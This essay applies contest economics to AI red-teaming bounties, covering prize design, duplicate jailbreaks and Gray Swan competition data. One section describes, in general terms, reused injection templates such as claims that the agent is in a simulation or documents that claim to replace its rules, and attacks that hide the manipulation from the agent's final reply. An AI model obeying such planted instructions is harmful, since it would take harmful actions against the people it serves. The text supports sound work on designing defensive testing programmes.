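Testers usually don't know each other's ability so precisely. Chawla and colleagues assume that each person knows only their own skill, and that the quality of an entry is skill multiplied by effort. They prove that the best entry accounts for at least half of the total quality on average. In their proof, each tester's effort depends on P, the probability that they are the most skilled of the n entrants. If an entry's quality were simply proportional to P, total quality would be proportional to the average of P, which is 1/n. The best entry's contribution would be proportional to the average of P², which is 1/(2n−1), because a tester's work counts towards the best entry only if they win. The best entry's share would then be n/(2n−1), the same as in the benchmark with identical testers. More skilled testers also have more reason to work hard for a given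 chance of winning, so the best entry's share is usually somewhat larger. With ten testers and skills spread evenly between zero and a maximum, it is 55%.

Chawla and colleagues compare all-pay contests with ordinary contracting, where only the chosen supplier does any work. For a broad class of skill distributions, the best entry in a contest with a suitable minimum standard is at least half as good as the work the best contracting arrangement would produce. The standard helps most when there are few entrants. In their example with evenly spread skills, it improves the best entry by a third on average with two entrants, but by only 1% with ten.

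### One prize or several?

Chawla and colleagues find that winner-takes-all produces a higher-quality best entry than any other fixed division of the prize money by rank. Those other divisions include the one they describe at the programming site TopCoder, where the winner gets two-thirds and the runner-up one-third.

Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, studied total effort instead, again with privately known ability. A single prize draws out the most total effort if each extra unit of effort is no harder for a contestant than the last, but several prizes may be better if each extra unit is harder. Effort could realistically get harder in this way for testers who work in their spare time, since a fifth evening in one week is harder to give up than the first.

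A bigger first prize encourages all contestants, especially the most able. A second prize encourages average and weaker contestants, but the most able ease off because they lose less by coming second. In the 2000 draft of their article, Moldovanu and Sela work through an example with three contestants whose costs of effort can differ by up to a factor of two. When costs rise in proportion to effort, splitting the money into two equal prizes lowers expected total effort by 15%. When costs rise with the square of effort, the best division is about 63% for first place and 37% for second, but this draws out only about 4% more effort than a single prize.

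Later work gives further reasons to split the prize money. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, found that many prizes of different sizes draw the most effort from a large field if contestants are risk-averse or face rising marginal costs of effort. Gray Swan's payments to the top 40 or 100 people on a leaderboard fit that finding. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, found a condition under which a single prize is still best despite rising marginal costs, so in a smaller field those costs alone do not show that splitting the money is better.

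Some testers may decide only whether to enter, and then do their best. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, found that a sponsor should offer such testers many equal prizes if entering costs everyone the same. With a $10,000 budget and an entry cost of $200 each, the ideal number of prizes is somewhat below 50, as long as enough people might enter, so each winner gets a little more than their costs. If entry costs differ, a winner-takes-all contest still produces a best entry at least a third as good as the ideal contest would.

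Testers can also choose between a method that reliably produces a modest result and a long shot that might produce an excellent one. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) models contestants who choose their risk as well as their effort. In this model, winner-takes-all maximised expected effort for many kinds of effort cost, including costs that rise steeply. This may be the closest of these models to jailbreaking, where choosing what to try is a large part of the work, but testers in it still choose their effort in advance.

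### Trying until something works

In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's search contest, testers instead decide after each attempt whether to continue. N testers compete for a prize W without seeing how the others are doing. Each attempt costs c, and the best submission wins.

Suppose that everyone stops at the first attempt that reaches a certain standard, and let p be the probability that an attempt reaches it. A result that only just reaches the standard is worth nothing, because every rival will submit something better. But the standard is by definition the point at which a tester doesn't mind whether to submit or continue, so continuing must be worth nothing on average as well. One more attempt costs c. With probability p it reaches the standard, and it then has a one-in-N chance of being the best. Otherwise the tester is back where they started, in a position worth zero. Therefore

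p·W/N − c = 0, which gives p = Nc/W

Each tester needs 1/p = W/(Nc) attempts on average, so all of them together make W/c attempts, at a total cost of W. As in the benchmark, testers spend the whole value of the prize. With a $10,000 prize and attempts costing $20 each:

| Testers | Chance that an attempt reaches the standard | Attempts per tester | Total attempts | Best submission | Submissions to judge |
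|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 250 | 500 | About a 1-in-750 result | 2 |
| 10 | 2% | 50 | 500 | About a 1-in-550 result | 10 |
| 50 | 10% | 10 | 500 | About a 1-in-510 result | 50 |

Accepted results are spread evenly, by rank, over the top share p of all possible results, so the best of N is on average p/(N+1) from the top. This gives the figures for the best submission, which is on average within the best 0.2% of attempts in all three cases. The cost of judging changes much more. If triage costs $50 per submission, the total is $100 with two testers and $2,500 with fifty.

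In the benchmark, one person putting $10,000 of effort into one entry would produce far more than the best of ten people who shared the same total effort. Here, dividing the search loses nothing, because one person making 500 attempts would find a 1-in-501 result on average, no better than the best result from fifty people making ten attempts each. Two testers do slightly better because each keeps trying until they find a 1-in-250 result. That small advantage could matter to a sponsor if very rare jailbreaks are much more dangerous than fairly rare ones.

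The division of the money also matters less than in the models with hidden ability. With several prizes, Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that

p = c/(average prize − last prize)

where the average is taken over all N testers, including those who get nothing. A tester about to make an attempt has no idea where an acceptable result will rank, and every rank is equally likely, so its expected value is the average prize. With ten testers, a single prize of $10,000 averages $1,000 per tester. So do three prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. In both cases p is 2% and the testers make 500 attempts. The sponsor can divide the budget among the higher ranks in any way, provided that a better rank never pays less and last place pays nothing.

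Ozdenoren and Erkurt contrast this with Moldovanu and Sela's result, but the difference comes largely from their assumption that testers are equally able. Moldovanu and Sela cite an earlier finding by Barut and Kovenock that how the prizes are divided also makes no difference in an ordinary all-pay contest with identical players. In a real programme with a few highly skilled testers and many beginners, dividing the prizes differently probably would change who makes an effort.

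The figures in the table depend on three further assumptions:

- **Independent attempts.** One attempt's chance of success does not depend on what anyone has tried before. If testers repeat each other's approaches, 500 attempts explore less than the number suggests. If they learn from their failures, later attempts should do better than earlier ones.
- **One winner.** Only the ranking of submissions matters, and the sponsor cares about the quality of the best. A second submission that reveals a different flaw counts for nothing.
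- **Unlimited search.** Testers can go on for as long as they like, with no deadline or cap on attempts.

Dropping the last assumption changes the result when there are few testers. If each tester can make at most 100 attempts and submit the best of them, solving Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equation for two testers gives about 141 attempts in total instead of 500, and each tester expects a profit of about $3,590. Neither has to search as hard, because there is a fair chance that the other will run out of attempts without a good result. With ten testers, the total is back to 500 and the expected profit is almost nothing. A sponsor who gives two testers a week to search may therefore pay $10,000 for less than $3,000 worth of searching.

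### How many testers should compete?

Ozdenoren and Erkurt conclude that the ideal number of contestants is two when search is unlimited. They choose the best prize for each field size, then compare the expected quality of the winning result minus the prize. Adding contestants makes each one less selective, and two can already search as deeply as the prize makes worthwhile. If search is limited and exceptional results are far better than ordinary ones, a larger field can be better because it gives more chances to find one.

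In *When Everyone Can Submit*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also find that admitting two contestants is best, using a model where ability matters and luck doesn't. The organiser ranks everyone who registers by ability, admits only the top few and announces the ability of the best person excluded. When the pool of registrants is large, admitting two and giving the winner the whole prize makes the best performance a third better than admitting everybody. The benchmark with identical testers gives the same ratio, since the best entry gets $6,667 of effort with two testers and about $5,000 with a very large field. The organiser needs to know who is good beforehand, although the result held up in simulations with imperfect assessments.

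In Liu and colleagues' model, the length of the shortlist does not affect total performance. Zhang, who allows for rising costs, finds that admitting as many people as possible maximizes total effort. A smaller field therefore suits a sponsor who needs one excellent jailbreak more than it suits one who wants a lot of testing.

A sponsor cannot use any of these models to work out how many people to admit to find many different flaws. If each submission relies on a single flaw, two submissions can reveal at most two flaws, but the number revealed by fifty depends on which approaches the testers choose.

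### What happens when AI makes attempts cheaper

AI tools can write and vary prompts, which lowers c, the cost of an attempt. If c falls from $20 to $2 and the prize stays at $10,000, ten testers make 5,000 attempts instead of 500. They still spend $10,000 in total and break even. Each becomes ten times as selective, and the best submission improves from about a 1-in-550 result to a 1-in-5,500 result. The sponsor gets all of the benefit and still has only ten submissions to judge.

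This assumes that nobody else joins. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, everyone can enter without expecting a loss only while the number of testers times the cost of an attempt (Nc) is less than the prize (W). At $20 an attempt, the prize can support just under 500 testers making about one attempt each, and at $2, nearly 5,000. At that limit, people submit whatever they get first, and the sponsor has to judge thousands of mostly mediocre entries to find the best one.

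Other kinds of contest give some reason to expect more entrants. Liu and colleagues report that the number of competitors per contest rose sharply on the data-science site Kaggle and the freelance marketplace Freelancer after ChatGPT appeared. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in research funding proposals that people have linked to AI. It suggests that AI might bring the cost of effort close to zero, but leaves the design of such contests to future research. Gray Swan's rule that a person must drive each AI agent keeps c well above the price of computing power, which limits this effect but also means somewhat less searching.

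### Is a losing tester's effort wasted?

Lewenberg and colleagues distinguish between organisers who can use only the best entry and those who benefit from everyone's work. In the benchmark with ten testers, a $10,000 prize gets the first kind of organiser $5,263 worth of effort and the second kind $10,000 worth.

A red-teaming sponsor is somewhere in between. Losing submissions may reveal other flaws, and even failed attempts are evidence of how robust the model is. If 500 independent attempts all fail, the sponsor can be fairly confident that the true success rate is below 0.6%, because at that rate all 500 would fail only about 5% of the time. After 50 failures, the sponsor can only be as confident that the rate is below 5.8%. A sponsor deciding whether a model is ready for release might value this evidence as much as another jailbreak.

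The sponsor gets the evidence only if it records the attempts. In the search contest with ten testers, 490 of the 500 attempts never become submissions. If testers work on the sponsor's platform, the sponsor can log every attempt. If they work elsewhere and send in only their best results, the sponsor sees ten successes and doesn't know how many failures preceded them.

Failures are also weaker evidence if nobody tried very hard. In the benchmark, about half of the ten testers put in less than $20 of effort, so their failures would be little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. When contestants can earn points on many models, they will tend to avoid the difficult ones, so few successes on a model may partly reflect few serious attempts. Records of time spent and methods tried would help show whether a model is robust or just wasn't seriously tested.

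Losing testers are not paid for their part in producing this information. In the models above, somebody always wins, so testers as a group recover what they spend, even though most individuals do not. A bounty for meeting a fixed standard may have no winner. If testers in OpenAI's $25,000 GPT-5.5 programme had expected a 60% chance that anyone would succeed, the expected payout would have been $15,000, and they would have had no reason to put in effort worth more than that in total. When nobody succeeds, the sponsor gets evidence of robustness without paying for it.

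A sponsor could compensate losers, but the method affects how much testers search. Suppose the sponsor keeps the budget at $10,000 and guarantees each of ten testers at least $100. In the search contest, the chance that an attempt reaches the standard rises from 2% to 20/900, or about 2.2%. Each tester now expects a profit of $100, but total attempts fall from 500 to 450 because the guaranteed money no longer rewards searching.

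Paying $4 for every logged attempt would avoid that loss. The sponsor would put $8,000 into the prize and expect to spend $2,000 on attempts. Each attempt would then cost a tester $16 after the payment, so the prize would again draw 500 attempts (8,000/16). Losers would recover a fifth of their costs, and the sponsor would have a full record of the failures. However, anyone who could produce a thoughtless attempt for less than $4 would profit from submitting as many as the sponsor would accept.

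## Where do duplicate jailbreaks come from?

Duplicate jailbreaks arise in three ways. Ana and Ben may work separately, both try the approach that looks most promising, and find the same flaw. Ben may see Ana's jailbreak in a chat group and submit his own version of it. Or Ana may reuse her jailbreak on every model and behaviour that earns her points.

When two testers find the same flaw through separate searches, both spend time searching but only one flaw is found. Someone who copies or reuses a jailbreak skips most of the search, so the waste is mainly in triage and, under some pay rules, in payments. These two kinds of duplicates also need different remedies. For example, steering testers towards different approaches doesn't stop one person from submitting the same template 60 times.

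### When a larger crowd finds less

In the crowdsearch model of Gersbach and colleagues, everyone looks for the same object, so every find after the first is a duplicate. The sponsor invites n people and offers a prize V. Each person knows their own cost of searching but only the general spread of other people's costs. In equilibrium, people search if their cost is below a threshold c*, which equals what a searcher can expect to win:

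c* = V·P/(nF)

Here P is the probability that somebody finds the object and F is the probability that a given person's cost is below the threshold, so nF is the expected number of searchers. All searchers have the same chance of winning, so each one's chance is P/(nF). Inviting more people adds competition and lowers the threshold, so each person becomes less likely to search.

Sometimes this outweighs the benefit of having more people. In one of the paper's examples, scaled here to a $1,000 prize, anyone who searches is certain to find the object, but searching is expensive for nearly everybody. It costs half of the people more than $966.

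| People invited | Each searches if their cost is below | Chance that a given person searches | Chance that somebody finds the object | Duplicates as a share of expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $915 | 17.0% | 31.1% | 8.5% |
| 3 | $895 | 10.9% | 29.2% | 10.5% |
| 4 | $883 | 8.3% | 29.2% | 11.7% |
| 6 | $867 | 5.7% | 29.9% | 13.3% |

Four invitees are less likely to find the object than two, because competition puts off the few people whose costs are low enough for them to be interested. The chance of a find drops by only about two percentage points and starts to rise again with the fifth invitee. Adding an in-house expert can also backfire. If the expert always searches, competes for the same prize and has a 10.9% chance of success, a crowd of two plus the expert does no better than a crowd of three.

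The last column follows from the equation for the threshold. The expected number of finds is nqF, where q is a searcher's chance of success, and the expected number of first finds is P. Duplicates therefore make up a share of

1 − c*/(qV)

A lone searcher would expect to win qV, so duplicates are common when the prize is generous compared with the cost of searching. Gersbach and colleagues give another example in which search costs range from $250 to $1,250, the prize is again $1,000, and a searcher succeeds half the time. Even with unlimited invitees, only about three people search on average, and the chance of a find is 80%. Half of the finds are duplicates. Doubling the prize to $2,000 would raise the chance of a find to 98%, but it would also raise the share of duplicates to 75%.

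A sponsor offering a bounty for a very difficult jailbreak can probably worry less about inviting too many testers. Gersbach and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on costs, adding searchers always raises the chance that someone succeeds if each searcher's own chance is low enough. When success is that unlikely, testers have little reason to fear that a rival will also succeed.

Evidence from ordinary software bounties also favours large crowds. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public programmes on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. They suggest that each person brings a different mix of skills and can find only a limited number of bugs. However, well-known programmes may both attract more researchers and have more bugs, and records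 of rewards contain little information about people who searched and found nothing.

### Why two testers choose the same approach

In the crowdsearch model, people decide whether to search but not where. Suppose Ana and Ben have decided to spend a day testing an AI model, and each can try one of two approaches. Approach A has a 50% chance of exposing a flaw, and approach B has a 20% chance of exposing a different one. If an approach works, it works for anyone who tries it. The sponsor pays $1,000 per flaw, and testers who find the same flaw split the money.

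| | Ben tries A | Ben tries B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana tries A** | Ana $250, Ben $250 | Ana $500, Ben $200 |
| **Ana tries B** | Ana $200, Ben $500 | Ana $100, Ben $100 |

Ana does better with A whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So they both choose A, and the sponsor can expect 0.5 flaws. If one of them had tried B, the sponsor could have expected 0.7 flaws for the same two days of work.

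The sponsor could pay more for a flaw found through B. Once that prize exceeds $1,250, a tester who expects the other to try A is better off trying B. At $1,300, for instance, trying B is worth $260 on average and sharing A is worth $250. If one tester tries A and the other tries B, the sponsor's expected payments rise from $500 to $760. The extra $260 buys 0.2 more flaws on average, or $1,300 per additional flaw.

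However, both testers would still rather have A to themselves. If they can't agree who gets it and both reason the same way, each will choose at random between A and B in equilibrium. With a $1,300 prize for B, each chooses A 97% of the time, so both still choose it in about 95% of cases. At $2,500, each is equally likely to choose A or B, so they still choose the same approach half the time. Asking Ben to try B and paying him enough to make it worthwhile would work better than posting a higher prize for B and hoping someone responds.

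Whether the sponsor should separate the testers depends on the assumption that A works for both or for neither. If each tester instead has an independent 50% chance with A, at least one of them finds the flaw 75% of the time. The sponsor then expects 0.75 flaws when both try A and 0.7 when they separate, so it should prefer the overlap if the flaws are equally serious. Each tester would expect $375 from sharing A, so B's prize would have to exceed $1,875 to draw one of them away.

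Jailbreaking probably falls between these cases. A model either has a particular weakness or doesn't, but exploiting it takes skill and some luck. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. A second person may therefore succeed with an approach that failed for the first.

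### What happens with more testers and more approaches

With ten testers and the original $1,000 prizes, seven choose A and three choose B. Those who choose A expect about $71 each, those who choose B expect about $67, and anyone who switched would expect less. If both approaches work, the sponsor receives ten successful submissions but learns of only two flaws. The other eight are duplicates, even though the testers never communicated and all chose sensibly.

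Lemus and Temnyalov (2023), in *Diversification and Information in Contests*, find a similar pattern in a model where only one approach will turn out to be best. Contestants divide their investment among the approaches in proportion to how likely they think each one is to be best. An organiser who reveals which approaches look promising can therefore concentrate effort on them and leave too little for the others. Published jailbreak attacks and guides may have this effect, since everyone who reads them gets the same idea of where to start.

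Adding testers increases the number of approaches tried, but slowly. Suppose the best approach has a 50% chance of working, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on, and testers still split the prize for a flaw. Seven testers would divide into groups of four, two and one, and each would expect $125. Each doubling of the number of testers adds only one approach, so the sponsor would need about 15 testers to get someone to try a fourth approach and about 1,000 to get someone to try a tenth.

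Erat and Krishnan (2012) reach a similar conclusion in *Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces*, a theoretical study of open-ended design contests. In their model, people cluster in particular regions of the solution space, and the breadth of the search grows only logarithmically with the number of people. If everyone chooses their own approach, recruiting more people would therefore be an expensive way for a red-teaming sponsor to find unusual flaws.

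A prize for the single best result can encourage even more crowding. In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler (2019) represent approaches as points on a line from 0 to 1. Two suppliers each choose a point, and the one closer to an unknown ideal point produces the better result. Suppose the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. If Ben chooses the middle and Ana chooses 0.3, she wins only when the ideal is below 0.4, which is 40% of the time. Moving to the middle raises her chance to 50%. With a fixed prize, both end up in the middle, which is 0.25 from the ideal on average. If they had chosen 0.25 and 0.75, the closer of the two would have been only 0.125 from the ideal on average.

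Letina and Schmutzler show that a "bonus tournament" can lead the suppliers to try different approaches. After seeing the results, each supplier asks for either a low price or a high one, and the buyer chooses the better deal. A supplier with the high price can beat one with the low price only if its result is better by at least the difference in price. If two suppliers use the same approach, neither can have that lead over the other, so each has a reason to try something different.

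Their model has one ideal solution and assumes that no contract can specify the approach or the quality of the result. Jailbreak sponsors are in a better position because they can check whether an attack works, and they want to find many flaws instead of one best answer. Paying by approach is still difficult because a sponsor has to recognise an approach before setting a price for it. Lemus and Temnyalov report that almost no real contests set prizes this way.

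Testers may also spread out because they dislike being beaten. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) adds a penalty for being "scooped" to Kleinberg and Oren's model of how researchers choose projects. When equally able researchers pursue their own interests, the penalty raises the least they can achieve from half of what the best division of labour would to more than two-thirds. In the example of Ana and Ben, B would become the better choice for one of them if each disliked sharing a find as much as losing another $100.

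A first-finder rule can have a similar effect when testers know that some are faster than others. If Ben expects to win fewer than 40% of races against Ana, his expected reward from A falls below $200 and he should try B instead. The rule does little to separate testers who are evenly matched or don't know whom they are racing.

### Duplicates in ordinary bug bounties

In software bounties, researchers have often found the same bug. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research putting duplicates at 30–40% of submissions. It attributes them to competition between researchers, who may spend weeks on the same bug although only the first report earns a reward. Many of these duplicates probably came from independent search, because researchers commonly agree to keep a vulnerability private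 until the company has had time to fix it, which makes copying harder.

These figures are old and don't reliably predict what will happen with jailbreaks. A software company can often trace two reports to the same faulty code and remove the bug, whereas a jailbreak may exploit a tendency that the developer can't easily isolate. The percentage also leaves out people who gave up before submitting anything.

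Maillart and colleagues found that researchers move on when a programme becomes less rewarding. Across their 35 programmes, the rate of finds ten weeks after launch was about 40% of the rate after one week. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme. This movement reduces crowding because a new programme has many unreported bugs. But a tester who moves to a new AI model may be able to reuse an old jailbreak.

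### One template, many successes

The clearest evidence about reuse comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes that Gray Swan ran for several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Participants used indirect prompt injections to make AI agents take harmful actions, and in most cases they also had to keep any sign of the manipulation out of the agent's final reply.

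The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. Before counting, the researchers removed exact copies by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, so lightly edited copies stayed in. Identical attacks on different model-behaviour pairs also stayed in, because they compared only attacks on the same pair.

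To find templates, Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to turn each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. They linked any two attacks whose lists had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, and looked for linked groups covering at least three behaviours. They found five:

| Template, in general terms | Attacks | Behaviours | Models | Contributors |
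|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the agent is in a simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the agent's rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Formatted list of "high-priority" rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented settings for the agent's ethics | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless opening followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group. The attacks were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.92, and covered about half of the competition's 41 behaviours. Each of the next three groups also came from a single person, so four people produced 98 of the 117 attacks in the table.

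The five groups contain only 1.4% of the 8,648 successful attacks, or 4.4% if the researchers searched only their benchmark, a sample of 2,679 successful attacks. It is unclear which figure is right because they mention both "all successful attacks" and "the entire benchmark". The benchmark included at most nine attacks per pair, which would have removed some copies. Both figures probably understate reuse, since a tester who thoroughly rewrote a template for each behaviour would not appear in these groups.

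The pattern of successes over time also suggests reuse. For most models, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of the slowdown that Maillart and colleagues saw in software bounties. Successes rose sharply against several models, and the researchers link the rises for two of them, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, to the discovery of templates that worked widely. A tester who finds such a template can keep scoring without finding anything new. But successes may also have kept growing because the competition introduced new behaviours in waves, or because the models had so many flaws that testers were nowhere near running out.

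### How well attacks transfer to other models

Reusing an attack is worthwhile only if it works in more than one place. Dziemian and colleagues ran the attacks in their benchmark on all 13 models from the competition and two others. More than half of the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model in this test, but only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust.

Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred best. The 44 attacks that first broke Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates between 44% and 81% on every other model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although 25% to 64% of them worked on the more vulnerable models. A tester who breaks the hardest model can therefore expect the same text to score on many of the others.

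The researchers give several reasons for caution:

- Participants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they naturally are.
- Effort was uneven across models and behaviours, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.
- Most attacks ran only once per model, so some successes and failures were down to chance.

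A jailbreak that transfers between models can still be a useful submission. If Ana's template works on one model from Google and one from Amazon, each company has a flaw to fix that it may not have known about. But if a developer is paying to test only its own models, the second success reveals a flaw in another company's product. When a template works for 21 behaviours on the same model, the successes are more likely to come from one flaw, though the developer still learns how far that flaw extends.

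### Reused templates in the 2025 challenge

The 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge was much larger, with nearly 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the challenge's attacks as closely tailored to one model and behaviour, but reports that "a significant subset" worked on several behaviours and models with only minimal changes.

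One template had a blank where a tester could insert almost any harmful request. It worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a third on each of two models from other companies. If the researchers tested all 44 behaviours on each model, this one template succeeded about 96 times. Gray Swan's limit of one scoring break per person for each pair of model and behaviour would have allowed all of these successes.

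Attacks also transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A second success on such a model is more likely to be a true duplicate, because one company is responsible for both models and may be able to use the same fix. As in the later competition, attacks that beat robust models also tended to work on weaker ones.

Zou and colleagues do not report how many people submitted each group of similar attacks. The 2025 results therefore show that reusable templates existed and were valuable, but not whether the similar attacks came from the templates' creators or from other participants who copied them.

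### How much is copying?

The fifth template in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is the most likely to have been copied, since nine people submitted attacks based on it. They may have copied each other, taken the idea from the same public source, or arrived at it independently. Dziemian and colleagues mention shared familiarity with known techniques as a possible reason for such similarities.

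The wording of the nine people's attacks doesn't show whether they were copied. Their average similarity was 0.845, well below the 0.92 of the largest single-author group, but two other single-author groups averaged only about 0.83, so one person's variations on a template can differ as much as nine people's versions of it. Records of when each version appeared and what participants had shared in chat would be better evidence.

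Both analyses were also designed to find templates that work on different behaviours. The 2025 study linked attacks only if they had different target behaviours, and the later one kept only groups that covered at least three behaviours. Neither method would have detected 100 people using the same trick on a single behaviour, although that is where independent searches and copying would produce the most obvious duplicates.

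The evidence is therefore strongest for the same person reusing a jailbreak, at least among nearly identical attacks that work widely. Different testers probably often find the same jailbreak independently too, given the theory and the experience of software bounties, but nobody has measured this in these competitions. Copying is plausible whenever a tester can earn something from another person's jailbreak, but the share of duplicates that are copied is unknown.

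Even the overall duplicate rate depends on what counts as one flaw. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in the attacks, then sorted the more than 150,000 resulting descriptions into nearly 1,000 groups and eventually 27 broad strategies. More than 99% of the 8,648 successful attacks would be duplicates if each broad strategy counted as one flaw, but almost none would be if every different text did. The researchers noticed that some participants had reused one strategy many times, but kept those attempts because they saw no clear way to decide which to remove.

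A developer could get closer to the true figure by patching a model against one attack and checking which others stop working, provided the patch doesn't simply make the model refuse more requests of every kind.

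## If a jailbreak can be checked, why hold a contest instead of paying a fixed price?

A sponsor can check a jailbreak by running it again. Much of the economic case for contests concerns buyers who have no such quick test, such as the buyer of a logo or a scientific discovery. For a jailbreak that works, a fixed price is usually simpler and fairer, because testers can decide whether to search without guessing how many others are searching. Contests still have advantages for a sponsor that has a strict budget, doesn't know how hard its model is to break, or cares about qualities that a rerun can't measure.

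### Why buyers hold contests

Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, consider a buyer who wants an innovation but could not prove its quality in court. Suppose the buyer promises $1,000 for excellent work and $200 for mediocre work. The buyer can save $800 by calling excellent work mediocre, and suppliers who expect this have little reason to do excellent work. A contest avoids this problem because the buyer must pay someone the $1,000, so lying about who did best saves nothing. A court only has to check that the prize was paid.

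*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) gives a different reason. If two salespeople work through the same recession, both sell less, but the recession doesn't affect which of them sells more. Paying by rank therefore protects them from shared bad luck. For red-teamers, that might be a model that is much more robust than anyone expected.

A contest also lets the sponsor set the total payout in advance. Gray Swan could announce $300,000 in prizes for its October 2026 challenge before anyone had submitted an attack.

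If both sides can rerun a jailbreak on the same system, most of Che and Gale's problem disappears, at least for the question of whether the jailbreak works. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, testers work on a version that reflects the safeguards currently running on the company's most advanced model. If those safeguards change before Anthropic checks a report, the jailbreak may fail even though it worked when the tester found it. A log of the original session would help establish whether it worked then.

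Rerunning a jailbreak doesn't show how hard it was to find, so luck that affects all contestants remains a problem. Ranking contestants solves this only partly, because there may be nothing to rank if no one breaks the model. Being able to check a jailbreak doesn't affect the budget argument.

### The same search under two pay rules

Suppose a search costs a tester $200 and has a 0.2 chance of producing a working jailbreak. At a fixed price of $1,500, the tester's expected gain is

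0.2 × $1,500 − $200 = $100

however many other people take part. Now suppose the sponsor instead divides a $3,000 pool equally among everyone who succeeds. If n testers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The sponsor then pays out the whole pool, and since all the testers have the same chances, each expects to gain

$3,000 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/n − $200

| Testers | Each tester's expected gain, fixed price | Each tester's expected gain, pool | Sponsor's expected bill, fixed price | Sponsor's expected bill, pool |
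|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $400 | $300 | $600 |
| 5 | $100 | $203 | $1,500 | $2,017 |
| 10 | $100 | $68 | $3,000 | $2,678 |
| 14 | $100 | $5 | $4,200 | $2,868 |
| 20 | $100 | −$52 | $6,000 | $2,965 |
| 50 | $100 | −$140 | $15,000 | $3,000 |

The pool pays more per tester when few people enter, but a fifteenth tester would turn everyone's expected gain into a loss. Testers usually can't see how many others are searching, so they may learn only afterwards that too many people had entered for the contest to be worth their time.

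Under the fixed price, the sponsor carries the risk. Each additional tester adds $300 to the expected bill, and more testers have a reason to join because each expects to gain $100. With 100 testers, the expected bill is $30,000. If their chances of success are independent, the actual bill will usually be fairly close to that. But if there is a 20% chance that the model has a flaw every tester will find, and otherwise nobody finds anything, the expected bill is still $30,000, but the sponsor will pay either nothing or $150,000 for 100 reports of the same flaw.

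A sponsor could limit the bill by paying only the first 20 successful testers, but this would turn the bounty into a race. Admitting only ten testers, with one payment each, limits the bill to $15,000 without making anyone's pay depend on how rivals perform. OpenAI's biology programme and Anthropic's jailbreak bounty both select testers by application, probably mainly to vet them, but this also limits how many payments the companies might owe.

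### Setting the price

The lowest price that covers a search is its cost divided by the chance of success, which is $1,000 in the example. A sponsor rarely knows either the cost or the chance of success. The next table keeps the cost at $200 and varies the chance of success. It assumes that testers know the chance and join the pool until one more tester would lose money.

| Chance of success | Price that just covers a search | Effect of a $1,500 fixed price | Effect of a $3,000 pool |
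|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2,000 | Nobody searches, because each would lose $50 on average | 9 testers find 0.9 jailbreaks on average, at about $2,040 each |
| 0.2 | $1,000 | Sponsor pays $500 more than necessary per jailbreak | 14 testers find 2.8 on average, at about $1,020 each |
| 0.4 | $500 | Sponsor pays $1,000 more than necessary per jailbreak | 14 testers find 5.6 on average, at about $535 each |

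The pool brings the payment per jailbreak close to the cost of finding one, even if the sponsor doesn't know that cost. This is the strongest remaining argument for a contest when jailbreaks are easy to check. It depends on testers judging the difficulty and the number of rivals reasonably well, and they bear the loss if they misjudge either.

If a fixed price is too low, the sponsor also learns little from receiving no submissions, since few people will have searched seriously.

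Sponsors can correct a price over time. Anthropic's maximum reward for a universal jailbreak was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in a May 2025 programme, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. It is now $35,000. OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026. Raising the price until someone succeeds shows roughly what a jailbreak costs to find, although testers who expect another rise may hold back jailbreaks they have already found. The rises may reflect stronger safeguards or more dangerous models, so they don't prove that the earlier prices were too low.

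Independent estimates could give sponsors a better starting point for setting a price. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A tester's costs will differ from an attacker's, but sponsors could at least use such estimates to see which models need a higher price.

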